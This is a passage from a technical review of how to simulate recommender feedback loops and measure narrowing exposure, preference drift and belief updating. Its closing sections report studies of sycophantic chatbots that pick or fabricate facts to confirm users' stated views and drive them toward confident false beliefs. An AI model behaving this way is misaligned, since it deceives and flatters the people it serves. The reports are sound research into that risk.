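All three rules that Curmei and colleagues propose keep preferences within fixed limits, whatever the system recommends. Other models have no such limits, and in them preferences and recommendations make each other more and more extreme.

In the simulations of Jiang and colleagues, a click raises the person's interest in an item by a small amount δ, and a pass lowers it by δ. At an interest of zero, clicks and passes are equally likely, so their effects cancel on average. At an interest of 1, the chance of a click is 73 percent, so interest rises by an average of 0.46δ per showing, and the rise speeds up as interest grows. For about half the items δ was negative, so clicks reduced interest, as in satiation. With 100 items, five shown at a time, every recommender except the random one soon narrowed both the feed and the person's top interests to the five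 items with the strongest positive reinforcement. Adding random noise to a recommender that already knew the person's interests perfectly made the narrowing worse, because the noise brought up items that reinforced themselves faster.

In a simpler version in the appendix, each showing of an item updates a person's interest μ in it by the rule new μ = (1 + k)μ + b. With b at zero and a starting interest of 1, fifty showings raise interest to 117 if k is 0.1 and reduce it to 0.005 if k is −0.1. By choosing the sign of k, the developer decides whether interest grows without limit before any recommender is involved.

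In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders infer a taste for one item from a taste for similar ones. The recommender in their own model makes that inference, giving each item a score, z, and converting it into a predicted chance that the person will like the item. The true chance is always a little more extreme than the prediction. The gap depends on z·e^(−z²), so it is largest for moderate scores and shrinks once an opinion is firm.

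For example, if the score is 0.5 and the person's sensitivity is also 0.5, the recommender predicts a 62 percent chance, but the true chance is 79 percent. When the recommender raises its estimate, the person's preferences shift again, so the prediction always remains below the true chance. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, in a sufficiently varied catalogue, the estimated preferences grow stronger at every step and never level off. They did not determine how fast this happens.

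Curmei and colleagues doubt both models. They find unlimited interest in one type of content implausible, and they point out that in the model of Kalimeris and colleagues the recommender's estimate directly determines the person's true preferences, which may get cause and effect wrong. Jiang and colleagues partly answer the first objection. Their theorems still hold when interest is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where it moves towards 0 or 1 instead of growing forever. Whether people really approach total devotion or aversion to whatever they keep seeing is an empirical question, and the streaming curves suggest that they don't with songs.

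Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video feed, with 37,000 people in each group. The participants' recommendations had averaged more than 25 percent borderline nudity for a week. The treatment cut the scores of such videos to a tenth. Over three weeks, the treated group saw less of this material, and their interactions with content rose by up to 2 percent. The feed had evidently been showing them too much of it. But the experiment doesn't establish that the feed had amplified their tastes, because satiation or the recommender's inaccurate estimates of fixed tastes would also explain the result.

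### When engagement and variety both improve

Curmei and colleagues constructed a case in which high engagement and a varied history wrongly suggest that a recommender serves people well. They measured engagement by average rating and diversity by the entropy of what a person consumed. A softmax recommender picks items at random, with weights that grow exponentially with predicted rating. For people with fixed tastes, it achieves the best possible trade-off between engagement and diversity.

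They then added "momentum" by restricting the choice to items in the direction the person's estimated preferences have just moved. This recommender does worse than the plain softmax when tastes are fixed, but better on both measures under mere exposure at a rate of 0.1, because it keeps pushing the person's tastes in circles around the catalogue.

A viewer under such a policy might care about little besides cooking in January, chess in March and astronomy in May. Her whole history would have high entropy even though her interests were narrow every month. A test therefore has to record her preferences at each step as well as her total consumption. The choice of rule also matters, because a simulator with fixed tastes would have ranked the two recommenders in the opposite order.

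### Choosing a rule

A developer who doesn't want to assume one particular effect can start from a more general model. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) represents a person's memory as the share of her past choices that went to each item, with older choices counting less. A function turns this memory into a score for every item, and she chooses each item on the slate with probability proportional to its score. If an item's score rises with its share of her memory, she comes to prefer what she has chosen often, and if it falls, she gets bored of it. Items that she sees but doesn't choose have no effect. Some of the paper's results require only that scores change smoothly and stay above a minimum, while others also assume that scores generally increase with familiarity.

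The developer still has to pick the function, and each of the simpler rules has weak points to check.

| Rule | What it assumes | Data that could reject it | Implausible prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Past exposure has no effect on taste | The same items earn different ratings in a different order | Without chance in the choice model, people pick one favourite forever |
| Mere exposure | Every showing increases liking, even of a bad item | Liking falls after many showings | One repeated item takes over a person's whole taste |
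| Satiation | Repetition wears interest down | Interest keeps rising with repetition | Nobody develops a lasting passion |
| Hedonic adaptation | Each person has a fixed baseline | Tastes stay changed long after exposure ends | Years of a one-sided feed leave no trace |
| Operant conditioning | Surprise drives taste | Surprising and unsurprising items shift taste equally | Ratings repeatedly boom and collapse |
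| Amplification | Interest and positive responses reinforce each other | Interest in frequent items levels off | People end up devoted or averse to everything they see often |

Developers can rarely settle these questions from ordinary logs, because the recommender is learning at the same time as the person. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a temporary campaign that kept engagement on a platform higher long after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests this happened because the recommender learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and kept giving them different feeds afterwards. A developer who fitted a mere-exposure rule to the platform's logs could easily mistake the change in people's feeds for a change in their tastes.

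Randomizing exposure helps show how preferences change. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports an experiment in which Netflix divided users into eight groups of about a million and, for five weeks, showed each group more of one category, such as series over films. The experiment was meant to check a model of how recommendations affect choices, so it doesn't show how tastes change. A similar trial could, if every group received the same slates for some weeks after the boost ended. Fixed tastes would then produce no difference between the groups. Mere exposure would leave a lasting preference for the boosted category, and satiation would leave a temporary dip. If people also have a baseline to return to, the preference would appear and then fade. The groups might well include people who fit each of these patterns, as the comic readers did, and the simulated population would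 then need a mixture of rules.

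## Measuring narrowed exposure and choosing the comparison

A simulation run produces a long record of slates, choices and preferences, which the developer has to reduce to a few numbers and compare with a baseline. The choice of measure can change the conclusion as much as the choice of baseline can.

### Variety within one person's feed

A common measure of variety is category entropy, which applies the entropy formula for a viewer's interests to the items in a slate. The formula is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each category's share of the items. Suppose the cooking viewer's slate has three cooking videos, one on chess and one on astronomy. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.37 bits. If a fourth cooking video replaces the one on astronomy, the entropy drops to 0.72 bits. The entropy of a five-item slate can't exceed 2.32 bits, so slates of different lengths aren't directly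 comparable. Figures that use different logarithms aren't directly comparable either. With natural logarithms, the same two slates score 0.95 and 0.50.

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares. Four astronomy videos and one cooking video also score 0.72 bits, so entropy would not change if a feed replaced the viewer's main interest with another. Entropy also treats all categories as equally different, so the result depends on how finely researchers divide the catalogue. In RecLoop, the simulation of Amazon shoppers in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, one recommender's entropy ended below its starting level when the researchers sorted toys into 41 categories, but stayed about 50 percent above it with 191.

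The same researchers also measure entropy inside the recommender. Some newer recommenders represent each item as a short sequence of codes, from coarse to fine. The variety of these codes can fall while the categories in people's lists stay just as mixed.

Drift is the distance between a person's current preferences and her initial ones. A simple version takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the initial and current shares. If the viewer's interests start at 70 percent cooking and 30 percent chess and end at 90 and 10, her drift is 0.2 and her entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.47 bits. If they end at 50 and 50, her drift is also 0.2, but her entropy rises to 1 bit. Drift therefore measures how much her preferences have changed, but not whether they have narrowed. Calculating it also requires her actual preferences, which a platform can only estimate.

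### Similarity between people

People can become more alike without any of them seeing less variety. The usual measure of how alike two people are is the Jaccard similarity of their lists, which is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either. Two five-item lists that share two items contain eight different items, so their similarity is 2/8, or 0.25. If two viewers each see five cooking videos and have none in common, their similarity is 0, even though both are seeing only cooking.

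The Jaccard similarity between two users' whole histories can also rise simply because the histories get longer. If two people each pick 100 items at random from a catalogue of 1,000, they will share about 10 of the roughly 190 items that either has picked, a similarity of about 0.05. By the time each has picked 500, the similarity is about 0.33, even though they have no shared taste and no recommender is involved.

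Catalogue coverage is the proportion of items that appear in at least one person's list. An item shown once counts as much as an item shown a million times, so researchers usually add a measure of concentration, the Gini coefficient:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / (2n²s̄)

Here n is the number of items, sᵢ is the number of people shown item i, and s̄ is the average of the sᵢ. G is 0 if every item gets equal exposure and close to 1 if a few items get nearly all of it. It doesn't measure which people see which items. When the items are physical places, it also leaves out crowding. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026), which simulates four large American cities, notes that earlier work on venue concentration did not account for a venue's capacity or the mix of incomes among its visitors.

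The measures can give very different results. For example, a catalogue has 25 videos, five on each of five topics, and five people each receive five videos. In one version, each person gets all the videos on a single topic, and in the other, everyone gets the same list, with one video from each topic.

| Measure | One topic per person | Same mixed list for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Average category entropy | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
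| Average overlap between people | 0 | 1 |
| Catalogue coverage | 100% | 20% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.8 |

By the last three measures, the single-topic feeds are perfectly diverse. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, point out that studies of filter bubbles have measured both kinds of change but called them by the same name. A simulation by Guy Aridor and others found that recommendations could keep one person's successive choices from growing more alike while making different people's choices more alike.

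### Four baselines

The developer has to compare any of these numbers with another to tell whether exposure has narrowed. Suppose that after a year with a new policy, the viewer's slate has four cooking videos and one chess video, for an entropy of 0.72 bits. The comparison slates below are invented but plausible.

| Baseline | Comparison slate | Entropy | Verdict on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
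| Her slate at the start | 3 cooking, 1 chess, 1 astronomy | 1.37 bits | Narrowed her by 0.65 bits |
| A random recommender | 2 cooking, 3 on other topics | 1.92 bits | Narrowed her by 1.20 bits |
| An ideal recommender | 4 cooking, 1 chess | 0.72 bits | No effect |
| No recommender | 5 cooking, which she finds herself | 0 bits | Broadened her by 0.72 bits |

Comparing exposure with the starting state also counts changes that would have happened anyway. Comparing it with a random feed makes almost any useful recommender look narrow, because personalizing a feed means leaving things out.

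An ideal recommender gives each person what she would truly enjoy most, so it allows for the fact that some people want a lot of cooking. This works well if tastes are fixed. If the policy has spent the year narrowing the viewer's tastes, however, an ideal recommender that uses her present tastes will serve the same narrow slate, and the comparison will show no harm. Running without a recommender comes closest to isolating the system's effect, but the simulator then needs a rule for how people find things on their own, and somebody has to invent it. (For a training penalty, Carroll and colleagues also let the developer specify which shifts count as safe.)

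When people see little variety, it is still hard to tell whether the system confines them or they want little variety. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, compare two kinds of simulated viewer under the same recommender. A language model plays 200 film viewers for eight rounds, once as explorers told to watch some films outside their tastes and once as passive viewers told to rely on the recommendations. The score, called Bubble Escape Potential, is the number of categories in the explorers' lists divided by the number in the passive viewers' lists, averaged over the rounds. A low score means that exploring does little to broaden the lists.

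A random recommender scored 1.35, and TiCoSeRec, which bases its predictions on the order of a person's past choices, scored 1.24. A random recommender doesn't respond to behaviour, so one would expect it to score 1. It presumably scored higher because the explorers browsed more pages and so saw more categories. TiCoSeRec's 1.24 therefore looks worse than it would if the baseline were 1. Feng and colleagues also found that replacing 30 percent of the recommendations with random items slightly lowered the score, which returned to its original level only when about 70 percent were random.

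The score should not be reported alone, because it is a ratio. If explorers see six categories and passive viewers see four, the score is 1.5. It is still 1.5 if a new policy halves both numbers.

### A conclusion that depended on one line of code

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, used an ideal recommender as their baseline. They simulated communities of 100 people with fixed tastes and added ten new items at every step. Each person picks one item per step and never picks it again. Her choice depends on how much she expects to like an item and on its place in the list, so an item in tenth place has to appeal to her about six times as much as the one at the top. The researchers tested recommenders based on popularity, item content, social ties and matrix factorization, which infers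 hidden tastes from everyone's choices. They also ran a random recommender, and averaged all results over ten random seeds. (The paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 steps, but its training schedules add up to 100.)

People with similar tastes ought to choose some of the same things, so the study looked for similarity beyond that. The researchers paired each person with the one the recommender estimated to be most similar to her. They calculated the Jaccard similarity of everything the two had consumed, then subtracted the similarity of the same two people under the ideal recommender. When a recommender trained only once, after 50 steps, people became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. When it retrained at every step after the first ten, all the recommenders except the random one raised similarity above the ideal level, and the excess kept growing without a matching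 gain in people's enjoyment. Those who enjoyed their items less than they would have under the ideal recommender had generally become more like their partners.

Winecoff and colleagues, from the team behind T-RECS, misread the pairing when they first tried to replicate this study. They assumed it matched people by their true preferences, which would keep the pairs the same throughout a run and across all the recommenders. The two versions of their code differ by one line out of hundreds. Averaged over 400 trials, the results with the original pairing supported the original conclusion that recommenders make people more alike than the ideal recommender does. With pairs based on true preferences, matrix factorization and content filtering made people *less* alike than the ideal recommender did, and the ideal recommender made them far more alike than the random one did.

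The way a researcher pairs users can change whether a recommender seems to have made them more or less alike. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same tastes, and so do Cara and Dan. Under the ideal recommender, each of these pairs has an overlap of 0.25, and no other pair overlaps. A second recommender wrongly estimates that Ana resembles Cara and that Ben resembles Dan, so those pairs overlap by 0.25 instead. If the researcher pairs people by these estimates, the overlap within each pair is 0.25, compared with 0 under the ideal recommender, and the second recommender seems to have made people more alike. If she pairs them by their true tastes, the overlap is 0, compared with 0.25, and it seems to have made them less alike. Averaged over all six possible pairs, the overlap is 0.083 under both recommenders, because the second recommender's error changes only which people overlap.

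Something like this probably explains the reversal. Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable and don't conclude that the original study was wrong. Chaney and colleagues had also tried pairing people at random, which uses neither the true preferences nor the estimates. Every recommender except the one that recommends at random still raised similarity above the ideal level, with popularity raising it most and content filtering least. Their claim that recommenders make a whole community more alike therefore doesn't depend on the disputed line, though their claim about people and their nearest neighbours does.

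### Drift towards one kind of content

*Algorithmic Drift* compares the choices simulated users make with a recommender to the choices the same users make without one. The simulation had 2,000 users and a catalogue in which half the items were labelled "harmful" and half neutral. Users counted as radicalized if at least 80 percent of their history was harmful, non-radicalized if 20 percent or less was, and semi-radicalized in between. Each user had fixed levels of resistance and inertia. Resistance was how often the user ignored the recommendations and searched the catalogue, and inertia was how often the user followed the recommender's ranking instead of their own taste when choosing from its list. The recommender was trained once and then responded to each user's growing history.

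The researchers ran each user through 50 trials of 100 steps and counted how often she went from one item to another, which gave them a map of her likely paths. Their Algorithmic Drift Score comes from random walks on this map. If a is the chance that a walk from a harmful item ends on a harmful item, and b is the chance that a walk from a neutral item does, the score is ab − (1 − a)(1 − b), or a + b − 1. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.3, the score is −0.1, a slight lean towards neutral content. The other measure, Delta Target Consumption, is the change in the harmful share of the user's history. If 2 of her first 20 items were harmful and 30 of the next 100 are, the share rises about 17 points, from 10 to 27 percent.

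Drift was strongest when semi-radicalized users made up 90 percent of the population. The recommender draws on the choices of similar users, and this middle group linked the two extremes. When the three groups were the same size, drift almost disappeared and the results matched those without a recommender. More inertia and less resistance both increased drift. When the researchers made 1 to 10 percent of choices random, non-radicalized users consumed slightly more harmful content, but their drift scores stayed the same because the random choices didn't make them more likely to stay on harmful paths.

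Neither score measures narrowing. When a user goes from 10 to 50 percent harmful content, she has drifted a long way, but the entropy of her history has risen from 0.47 bits to 1. Developers who looked only at variety would count this as an improvement. Although the paper refers to preferences, the scores don't measure changes in taste either, because the rule for what a user would choose unaided stays fixed and only her consumption drifts.

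### The diversity paradox

Some studies find that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied while concentrating everyone's consumption on fewer items. Researchers call this the diversity paradox, although the two effects are compatible. For example, ten shoppers might each buy a different favourite product ten times. A recommender then persuades each of them to replace six of those purchases with three packs of coffee and three of vitamins. Each shopper now buys three products instead of one, but coffee and vitamins account for 60 percent of all sales. The Gini coefficient of sales across the 12 products rises from 0.17 to 0.43.

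Barlacchi and colleagues' 2025 simulation used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers in 1,561 product categories. They tested seven recommenders at six levels of reliance on recommendations, ran each combination three times, and compared the results after two years. Going from no reliance to full reliance lowered the average individual Gini coefficient by between 11 percent (with LightGCN) and 35 percent (with NeuMF), which they interpret as greater individual diversity. Medium and heavy buyers accounted for nearly all of this drop, while the lightest tenth of buyers hardly changed. Collective diversity fell by up to 28 percent under LightGCN but ended at about the same level under NeuMF as without recommendations. Similarity between shoppers rose by 110 percent under LightGCN and fell by 33 percent under NeuMF.

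The 2026 study by Barlacchi and colleagues covers 1,021 shoppers with 1,448 items and 366 Last.fm listeners with 9,254 artists. Among shoppers, full reliance on the SpectralCF recommender raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95, and similarity between people more than doubled under three of the eight recommenders. Among listeners, similarity rose by at most 15 percent. The researchers called the apparent gains from greater reliance "illusory" because individual diversity, measured with the individual Gini coefficient, declined month by month. That seems too strong, since a person's diversity can fall from its starting level and still be higher than it would have been without a recommender.

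More seriously, the measure itself may have produced some of the decline. Both studies calculate the individual Gini coefficient only over items the person has already consumed, so it reflects how evenly she divides her attention among them, not how many there are. A listener who plays two artists ten times each scores 0, or perfect diversity. One who plays ten artists, one of them eleven times and the others once each, scores 0.45, or less diverse. By entropy, the second listener is more diverse, at 2.42 bits compared with 1 bit. In Barlacchi and colleagues' own results, listeners who relied on SpectralCF had lower individual Gini coefficients because they spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew, and the researchers warn against reading this as exploration.

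The coefficient also tends to rise as a purchase history gets longer. A new shopper has bought most things once, so her purchases are nearly even, but they become less even as she returns to her favourites. If the monthly figures include everything bought so far, as the definition suggests, some of the decline in diversity would appear even if her habits never changed. This could help explain why the decline also appeared among simulated people who never followed a recommendation. Calculating the coefficient separately for each month's purchases would remove most of this effect.

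### What a test should report

A developer who reports a single number leaves readers unable to check for any of these problems. A usable report would include at least the following:

- One measure each of variety within a person's feed, overlap between people and concentration across the catalogue. Readers also need the list length, the level of categories and, for overlap, the rule for pairing people.
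- Results from several random seeds, with their spread as well as their average. The studies of Barlacchi and colleagues used three and five runs, and the T-RECS team used 400. Lucherini and colleagues also gave every recommender the same simulated people in each trial, so that a lucky draw of users could not favour one of them.
- The baseline, and the result against at least one other. If the baseline is a run without a recommender, the report should state how people find things in it.
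- Exposure and choice as separate figures. RecLoop measures lists before anyone chooses from them, whereas Chaney and Barlacchi and their colleagues measure what people consumed. If a viewer's slate always has three cooking videos and two on other topics, and she always picks cooking, her exposure has an entropy of 1.37 bits and her choices have none. Adding more topics to her feed might not change what she watches.

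## Measuring whether simulated people stop updating their beliefs

A viewer who picks cooking every time may simply believe that she would dislike everything else. Where a feed or a chat assistant deals in factual claims, users' beliefs can also narrow. To measure this, a developer needs a standard for how far a belief should move given new evidence, usually Bayes' rule.

Suppose a person gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that a certain diet relieves arthritis. She then hears the result of a study that had a 70 percent chance of being right, whether or not the diet works. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by the probability of that result if the diet works, divided by its probability if the diet doesn't work. Her odds start at 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A favourable result multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, which raises them to 3.5, a probability of 0.78. An unfavourable result multiplies them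 by 0.3/0.7, which lowers them to 0.64, a probability of 0.39.

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into addition, so each study moves her log-odds by 0.85, up or down, whatever she believed before. This makes log-odds a fairer scale than percentage points. If she had started at 0.99, the unfavourable study would have lowered her belief only to 0.98, and she would have looked stubborn even though she gave the study its full weight.

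### Responsiveness

Belief responsiveness is the change in a simulated person's log-odds divided by the change that the evidence warrants. A score of 1 means that she gave the evidence its full weight, and 0 means that she ignored it. The unfavourable study warrants a change of −0.85. If her belief drops only from 0.6 to 0.55, her log-odds change by −0.20, and her responsiveness is 0.24. A developer can run the same simulated person under two policies, give her the same test evidence after each, and compare the scores.

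Real people often give new evidence much less weight than Bayes' rule would. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people worked with a scripted AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely it was to be right in future. Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but at about half the Bayesian rate. A score of 0.5 is therefore not a sign of harm by itself, though a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 under a new policy might be.

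That average combines two kinds of response. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the data and found that 67.3 percent of the changes in reported belief were exactly zero. The slope relating people's changes to the Bayesian ones was 0.494 overall but 0.949 among the reports that changed. The second figure excludes every report that didn't change, so it doesn't show that people in general are nearly Bayesian, and some of the zeros may be due to rounding. But a population in which everyone updates halfway differs from one in which most people don't update and the rest update fully, and a simulator that reproduces only the average could have either.

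Low responsiveness can also be correct when the evidence is weak. If studies of this kind are right only 55 percent of the time, the unfavourable one warrants a move of −0.20 in log-odds, and the person who went from 0.6 to 0.55 was almost exactly right. She scored 0.24 because the developer assumed the studies were more reliable than that. The strength of the test evidence also needs to stay the same across policies, because people tend to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021).

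A well-founded prior is another good reason to move little. Biswas and colleagues represent a person's prior belief about the AI as an imagined track record of S trials, of which a share p₀ were successes. After c real successes and f failures, her belief should be

(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

If p₀ is 0.6, one failure lowers her belief to 0.55 when S is 10, but only to 0.59 when S is 100. Both updates follow Bayes' rule, and the smaller one is justified if she really has seen the equivalent of 100 trials. If she has instead counted the same opinion many times, as people do in the model of Qiu and colleagues, her confidence is unjustified. She responds to the next piece of evidence in the same way in both cases, so the simulator has to record where her confidence came from.

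A score near 1 can be misleading too. *BASIL* (2025) measured how language models themselves update their beliefs. When a model updated too little, social pressure to agree with the user usually brought it closer to the Bayesian answer, because the pressure happened to push in the same direction as the evidence.

### Predictable drift

An ideal reasoner cannot predict which way her own belief will move next. If she expected it to rise, she would already have raised it. Her expected later belief therefore equals her present one, and mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

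The arthritis example satisfies it. At a belief of 0.6, the person should expect a favourable study with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.54. Her belief then rises to 0.78 with probability 0.54 or falls to 0.39 with probability 0.46, which averages to 0.6.

Now suppose an assistant passes on only favourable studies, and she assumes they are unfiltered. Her belief always rises to 0.78 after the first study and 0.99 after the fifth, whether or not the diet works. Because she gives each study exactly the weight it would deserve if nobody had selected it, her responsiveness stays at 1 and the problem shows up only in the drift.

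A companion test checks whether she has become certain with too little change in her beliefs. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* proves that, for a Bayesian, belief movement equals uncertainty reduction on average. Movement is usually measured as the squared change in belief, and the uncertainty of a belief p is p(1 − p). In the example, movement and uncertainty reduction both average 0.037 when the studies are unfiltered. When the studies are filtered, her movement is 0.032 while her uncertainty falls by 0.067.

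A person can reason well and still fail the martingale test. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, points out that the test assumes she is right about how her evidence arises. In his example, a person's belief starts at 0.5 and always rises, to 0.8 a quarter of the time and to certainty otherwise. She may be perfectly Bayesian if she thought that discouraging signals were possible and none ever came. Without knowing what a person assumes about her sources, an observer can reconcile almost any change of belief with Bayes' rule. A developer who wrote the simulated person's updating rule knows those assumptions, so a failure points to the supply of evidence. With a real person, the failure could come from the evidence or from her reasoning.

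The choice of claims also matters. If the diet works and the person sees unfiltered studies, her belief rises to 0.66 on average because she is learning. A fair test therefore needs many claims, and about 60 percent of the claims she rates at 0.6 should be true. It also needs a baseline run without the assistant, because people's beliefs may drift predictably anyway. *polarization is not standard bayesian*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that ideological sorting causes such drift.

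### The martingale score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the test into a single number. They fit a line through many pairs of starting beliefs and later changes:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope, M, is the score. It is positive if high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, a pattern called belief entrenchment, and zero for an ideal reasoner. A developer should also report the average change, because the slope can miss one-sided persuasion. The table shows results, averaged over many claims, for four people who start at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and each receive one signal from the 70 percent source.

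| What the assistant passes on | Average change | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0 |
| Only signals in favour of the claim | +0.16 | −0.11 |
| Only signals for the side each person leans towards | 0 | +0.49 |

He and colleagues applied the score to language models' own reasoning, not to users. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model rated the belief expressed at each step. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for paper acceptance. The last average ignores signs, and it falls to 0.057 if the three negative slopes are counted as negative. At a slope of 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 gains 0.06 on one that starts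 at 0.2 with every step. Steeper slopes went with less accurate forecasts. He and colleagues suggest applying the score to people and AI systems together, but leave that to later work.

Errors in measuring beliefs distort the slope. If a person whose belief is 0.6 reports 0.7 by mistake and then 0.6, her belief seems to have fallen when it hasn't changed. When independent errors make up a tenth of the variance in starting beliefs, even an ideal reasoner gets a slope of about −0.1. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this in a study of five newer models that chose chemistry and biology experiments. The models overreacted to incoming data and showed no entrenchment. Together, the two studies suggest that entrenchment depends heavily on the task, and perhaps on whether real data arrive. A simulator that stores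 beliefs as numbers avoids the measurement error, but the error returns if a developer has to infer beliefs from text.

### Narrowing by someone who reasons well

A person can pass all these tests and still narrow what she consumes. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, model people with fixed tastes who don't know how much they will enjoy an item until they try it. Trying one item also tells them something about similar items. They choose whichever untried item has the highest value of

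expected enjoyment − ½ × risk aversion × uncertainty

where uncertainty is the variance of their belief about the item.

In the paper's small example, a person expects to get 0 from each of four items. She tries one and gets −0.5. She now expects −0.25 from the two items most similar to it and −0.125 from the least similar one. But she has also become more certain about the two similar items, whose variance is 0.75, compared with 0.94 for the least similar one. If she doesn't mind risk, she tries the least similar item next. If her risk aversion is above 4/3, she picks one of the similar items, even though she expects less from it, because she is more certain what she will get.

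The full simulation has 200 items arranged in a ring, and each person picks 20 of them. It runs 100 populations of 100 people for every combination of settings. Without a recommender, people's successive choices moved closer together over time, and more so when the people were risk-averse or when similar items had similar values. A recommender that told people how much others generally valued each item weakened this effect but also made people more like one another. When the values of similar items were unrelated, nobody's choices narrowed.

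Low variety wasn't necessarily bad for the simulated people. Among those who didn't mind risk and had no recommender, the ones with the most varied histories enjoyed their choices less. They had often tried something new because an earlier choice disappointed them. If a simulator left out people's beliefs about untried items, narrowing caused by those beliefs would look like a change in taste. The remedy would be different, since a viewer who wrongly expects to dislike astronomy may only need better information about it.

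### Talking to a sycophantic assistant

Several recent models replace the recommender with a chatbot. In Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, a user begins undecided between a true and a false view. In each round, she states one view, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth. With probability π, it gives whichever answer will most strengthen the view she just stated, even if it has to make the answer up. Otherwise, it reports one of the two facts at random. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

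The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how many users became at least 99 percent sure of the false view. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot. The share was significantly higher even when π was 0.1, and it reached half when π was 1. Restricting the chatbot to true facts helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which facts to mention. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how much, did much better, but they were still at risk from moderate sycophancy. A chatbot that selected true facts misled these users more than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

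The martingale test can miss this kind of failure. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* proves this for an assistant that generates evidence as though the user's stated hunch were true. If she believes the diet claim at 0.6, she states it 60 percent of the time, and the evidence then has a 70 percent chance of favouring it. She states the opposite the other 40 percent of the time, and the chance is then 30 percent. Favourable evidence therefore arrives with probability 0.54, exactly as she expects from an honest source, so her average belief stays at 0.6. Yet over a long conversation she becomes nearly certain of one side, regardless of which is true. To catch this, a developer has to count how often confident simulated people are wrong, which is easy in a simulator because the developer decides what is true.

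The paper also tested the idea on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three are even. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5 percent found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points out of 100. When an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot supplied the examples, 5.9 percent found it and average confidence rose by 5.4 points. This is good evidence that selected examples make learning harder, at least in a short puzzle with little at stake.

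Experiments with more familiar decisions suggest the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Chatting still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82.3 percent of the 249 experts surveyed had expected it to drive them apart. A version made more sycophantic reduced this convergence but did not leave people further apart than those who had no chatbot.

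Conlon and Schwardmann think users allow for the usual amount of flattery and still extract useful information. If so, simulated people who take every message as unfiltered will exaggerate the danger, at least for single decisions; the experiment did not test conversations of 100 rounds. The responsiveness score should also account for filtering. A user who knows that her assistant can always find a favourable study should not change her belief when it produces another. If a developer calculates the warranted change as if the studies were unfiltered, the user will score 0 for the most sensible response.

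For whole populations, the evidence is mixed. In addition to their mathematical model, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that drew its views from theirs. After 200 rounds on each of four contested topics, the group had converged near one end of the opinion scale. The simulated people received no outside evidence, so the result doesn't show that they would have resisted it. The researchers also analysed a year of real chats from 167,062 users. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. Variety turned downward when the site switched to updated models, although the researchers could not rule out other causes.

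In most of these models, evidence is a number or a coin flip, but assistants write prose. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated person who can respond to prose. Her beliefs form a small network in which, for example, thinking that short videos reduce attention spans makes her more likely to think that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each message into arguments and rates their direction and strength. A fixed rule then adjusts the probabilities in the network, and the language model writes her reply. Because her beliefs are stored outside the language model, the simulation doesn't rely on it to update beliefs as people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports mixed results on that task. A developer can read her beliefs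 after every message and calculate her responsiveness, but the warranted move now depends on a language model's rating of each argument.

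## Using language models as simulated users

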